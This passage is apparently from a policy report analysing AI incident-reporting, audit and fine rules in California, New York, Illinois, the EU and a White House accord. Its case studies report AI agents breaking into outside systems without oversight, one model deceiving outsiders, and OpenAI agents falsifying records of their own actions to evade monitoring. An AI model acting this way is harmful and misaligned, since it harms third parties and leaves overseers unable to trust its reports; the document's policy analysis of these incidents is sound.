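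These thresholds are very high. Read literally, they would let a developer wait until somebody was hurt before telling the state that a thief had copied the weights of even the most dangerous model. That is a strange rule, because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the weights. With early warning, the government could look for the thief, and hospitals and power companies could prepare for attacks.

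Legislators had some reason to keep the definition narrow. A small state office that receives thousands of reports about minor misbehaviour may overlook an important one. But thefts of frontier models' weights should be rare, so a duty to report every one would add little to the office's work.

New York may be able to fix some of this without passing another law. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state's new office can make rules. Under the Act, these rules can include additional reporting requirements, though a court might object if the office tried to rewrite the definition itself.

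The public will see little of what developers report. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws and promise only anonymised annual summaries. Secrecy probably makes companies more candid, and publishing detailed reports could help attackers. But when a summary shows few incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell whether few occurred or developers failed to report them.

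### The Illinois audit

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a company to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later.

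The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count. It is less clear whether Accenture, which makes money when its clients adopt Claude, has a financial interest in Anthropic. If the phrase covers only ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic in Illinois despite their commercial partnership. METR is less likely to be disqualified because it takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, although its free computing credits might count under a strict reading.

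Auditors check whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the quarterly risk summaries and the ban on misleading statements. That section does not include the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Auditors can still examine incident handling indirectly, because the framework must describe it and the developer must follow the framework.

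The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how employees and contractors carry them out. This is one of the better parts of the law. An auditor who took this requirement seriously would have had reason to ask about Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the biological-weapons classifiers were off for almost a year.

But the auditor doesn't have to assess whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promises very little can keep all its promises and pass. Since the state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, company lawyers have a reason to replace firm commitments with vague ones. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also compare companies with industry best practice. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by requiring a framework to explain how the company incorporates recognised standards. This requirement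 will matter more once detailed standards exist.

The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules make sense for policy documents, but they could severely hamper an auditor who has to analyse a billion words of agent transcripts, unless the company also provides the computers and software to do it on site.

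Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

The state receives the same redacted copy as the public, and the developer can apply those redactions even if the attorney general asks for access to the report. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, but the Act gives officials no clear right to demand one. In November 2026 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An Illinois official could therefore know no more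 about an audit than the public does, which defeats much of the purpose of having a regulator.

The public also may not see the first audit report until late 2028 or 2029, because the Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

### California's private certifiers

California considered a different role for outside checkers. Under SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, the state would have approved private groups, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers' models. Certification would have been voluntary, but an early version of the bill encouraged it by giving certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries.

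Supporters expect private experts to update standards faster than a legislature can. The worry is that certifiers would compete for customers and developers would choose the most lenient. The bill stalled in the legislature and did not become law.

Illinois avoids the legal shield but still lets companies choose their auditors. Although a company there cannot pay extra for a favourable audit, it can hire a friendlier auditor the next year.

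### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has stronger enforcement powers than any of the American states. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

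Companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate its compliance some other way.

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. It also brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched and found no one qualified. It must protect the model's weights against insiders and non-state attackers. The AI Office receives the full framework and model report, but the public may get only a summary. This is better than Illinois's arrangement because the regulator can see information the company would want to keep from rivals.

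The deadline for a first report depends on the kind of serious incident:

| Incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

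A breach has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, presumably because intruders may still be inside a system and stolen weights may still be spreading, so a few days can make a difference. A theft of weights is also reportable before anybody has been hurt.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how willing it is to use them against a large American company.

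### Were the July break-ins reportable?

The three break-ins that Anthropic found in its tests at Irregular are a good test case for all these rules because the dates are clear. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July 2026, began contacting the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Only California's law was in force then, but the other two can be applied as if they had been.

Anthropic easily counts as a large frontier developer, so the question is whether the break-ins were critical safety incidents. Nobody stole or altered any weights, and nobody was killed or injured, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident.

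The catastrophic-risk category comes closer to fitting what Claude did. The laws address cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes its actions. But the harm, mainly leaked credentials and access to private data, was far less than $1 billion in property damage.

The remaining category is deception. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the internet was a simulation, and its package deceived the outsiders who ran it. But the laws cover deception only when a model deceives its developer, and Anthropic reported no such deception. The exception for tests would not have applied, because Anthropic designed the exercise to measure hacking, not to provoke Claude into deceiving the company.

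So Anthropic did not have to report the break-ins under any of the three state laws. It probably did have to report them in Europe, at least those involving Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. The code covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model, though it is debatable whether these breaches were serious enough to require a report. It is less clear whether the European rules cover the internal research model, because the AI Act mainly governs models that a company puts on the market.

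The next table sets that answer beside the deadline that would have applied if the incidents had counted.

| Rules | In force on 24 July? | Reportable? | Deadline if reportable | Compared with publication on 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | 8 August | Anthropic was nine days early |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | 27 July | Three days late |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | 27 July | Three days late |
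| EU code of practice | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Probably | 29 July | One day late |

The last column is a little unfair to Anthropic, which could probably have met every deadline. A short confidential report takes less time to write than a public explanation, and New York and Illinois require only the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

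The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is harder to judge. Some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, which looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. If the falsification also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, California's law applied. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, so the 15 days would have ended on 4 August at the earliest, or later if OpenAI discovered the falsified records after 20 July.

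In July, the delay before anyone noticed the break-ins mattered more than the difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one, which has attracted a lot of attention from lawyers. All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Adopting New York's deadline in California would save 12 days, while a working alarm could have exposed the earliest of the three break-ins about three months sooner. The laws address slow detection only indirectly, by requiring large developers to describe how they identify incidents and to follow that description.

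The state laws also don't require a developer to tell the victims. Two of the three organisations that Claude attacked learned of it only because Anthropic contacted them. A company whose passwords have leaked needs to know more urgently than a state emergency office does. Data breach laws may sometimes require developers to notify victims, and a rule written for AI incidents could easily include the same requirement.

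A better definition would cover any case where a developer's model enters an outsider's system without permission. It would have covered the July break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face. It would exclude most of the tens of thousands of incidents under review in September, assuming most of them affected no one outside the companies.

### What a $1 million fine is worth

The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer has revenue of just over $500 million a year. A maximum first fine would cost it

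$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of its annual revenue,

or about what it earns in 17 and a half hours. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the same fine is 0.002%, which it earns in less than 11 minutes. The European maximum for that company would be 3%, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times as much.

A fixed fine is a smaller share of a larger company's revenue, so it deters the leading developers least. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue is deciding whether to conceal an incident, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the attorney general will find out. The expected fine is $500,000. If publicity could drive away even one large customer, the developer may expect to lose less money by concealing the incident than by reporting it.

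The audit requirement has a similar weakness, because skipping an audit could cost a developer less than having one done. METR spent about $400,000 in computing credits, not counting staff time, to analyse one incident at OpenAI over six days. A careful annual audit of a whole frontier company would probably cost several million dollars. In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for skipping the first audit and $3 million for skipping a later one.

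Few well-known companies would make that calculation openly. An attorney general's lawsuit would embarrass them, worry their customers and help anyone already suing them. Developers preparing to sell shares have even more to lose. But these pressures work best on companies that care about their reputation, and they would have some effect even without a fine. If legislators want the fine itself to matter, they should set it as a share of revenue.

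### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a softer approach than the states. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

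The text fits on one page and asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
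2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's promise about hacking clearly covers the July break-ins. Unlike SB 53, the promise has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It applies both during training and after release. In substance, the accord fits that summer's failures better than SB 53 does.

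The accord is much weaker on everything else. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government, the victims or the public about an incident. The accord sets no test of the auditor's independence and no timetable for the work. The auditor's findings go to the board, and nobody outside the company has to see them. A board committee may have little power at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

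The accord also creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) more accurately described it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it because, he said, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

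There is a decent case for starting with an accord. It took effect immediately, more than a year before Illinois's audits begin, and through it six competitors publicly endorsed outside checks. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which auditors badly need. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the state laws grew out of frameworks that developers had adopted voluntarily.

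The case against the accord is mostly about trust. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Asking those companies to police themselves is unlikely to reassure the public. The $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president doesn't help. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain its powers.

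Another complaint about federal policy is its secrecy. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that led to a separate, voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the confidential framework. People cannot judge whether the government's requests are sufficient without knowing what they are. Still, a confidential review may catch real problems, and some details of how officials test for weapons should stay secret.

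State law could unintentionally give the accord some force. Both New York and Illinois forbid developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company falsely claimed that an independent auditor was checking its controls, an attorney general could seek a fine. A company that copied the four layers into its published framework would also have to follow them. That obligation would help a careful company make its promise credible, but it also gives less careful companies a reason to leave the layers out.

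The accord can't replace the Illinois law, though. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and include both incident reporting and independent audits. The accord calls for audits but not incident reports.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described what he wanted to happen next. He would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run that it considered too dangerous. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

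These powers would apply much earlier in a model's development than anything in the state laws. California, New York and Illinois can fine a company for failing to publish a document about a model, but they can't stop it from training or releasing the model. The waiting period targets the kind of acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

Its effect would depend on how often such models appear. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days and needs each one to build the next. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 240 days, and a 90-day wait would stretch it to 270, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could do other useful work while they waited.

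Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already has METR and Accenture working inside it, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would cost it little, while a smaller rival would have to find and pay for its own. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but they also run established companies, so their support does little to answer the objection.

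The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would most hurt the company with the strongest internal model, and according to METR's evidence, Anthropic has been speeding up more than its rivals. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws could also spare start-ups most of the cost. If legislators are worried about regulatory capture, they can write the exemption without the companies' input.

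A more serious objection concerns developers that American law doesn't reach. AISI estimated in July that closed models led open-weight ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between about 30% and 75% of that lead if the other developers kept working at the same speed. Some of them might slow down, because they learn a good deal from the leaders' models. Congress would need to know more about how much they depend on those models to estimate how much of the lead a 90-day wait would use up.
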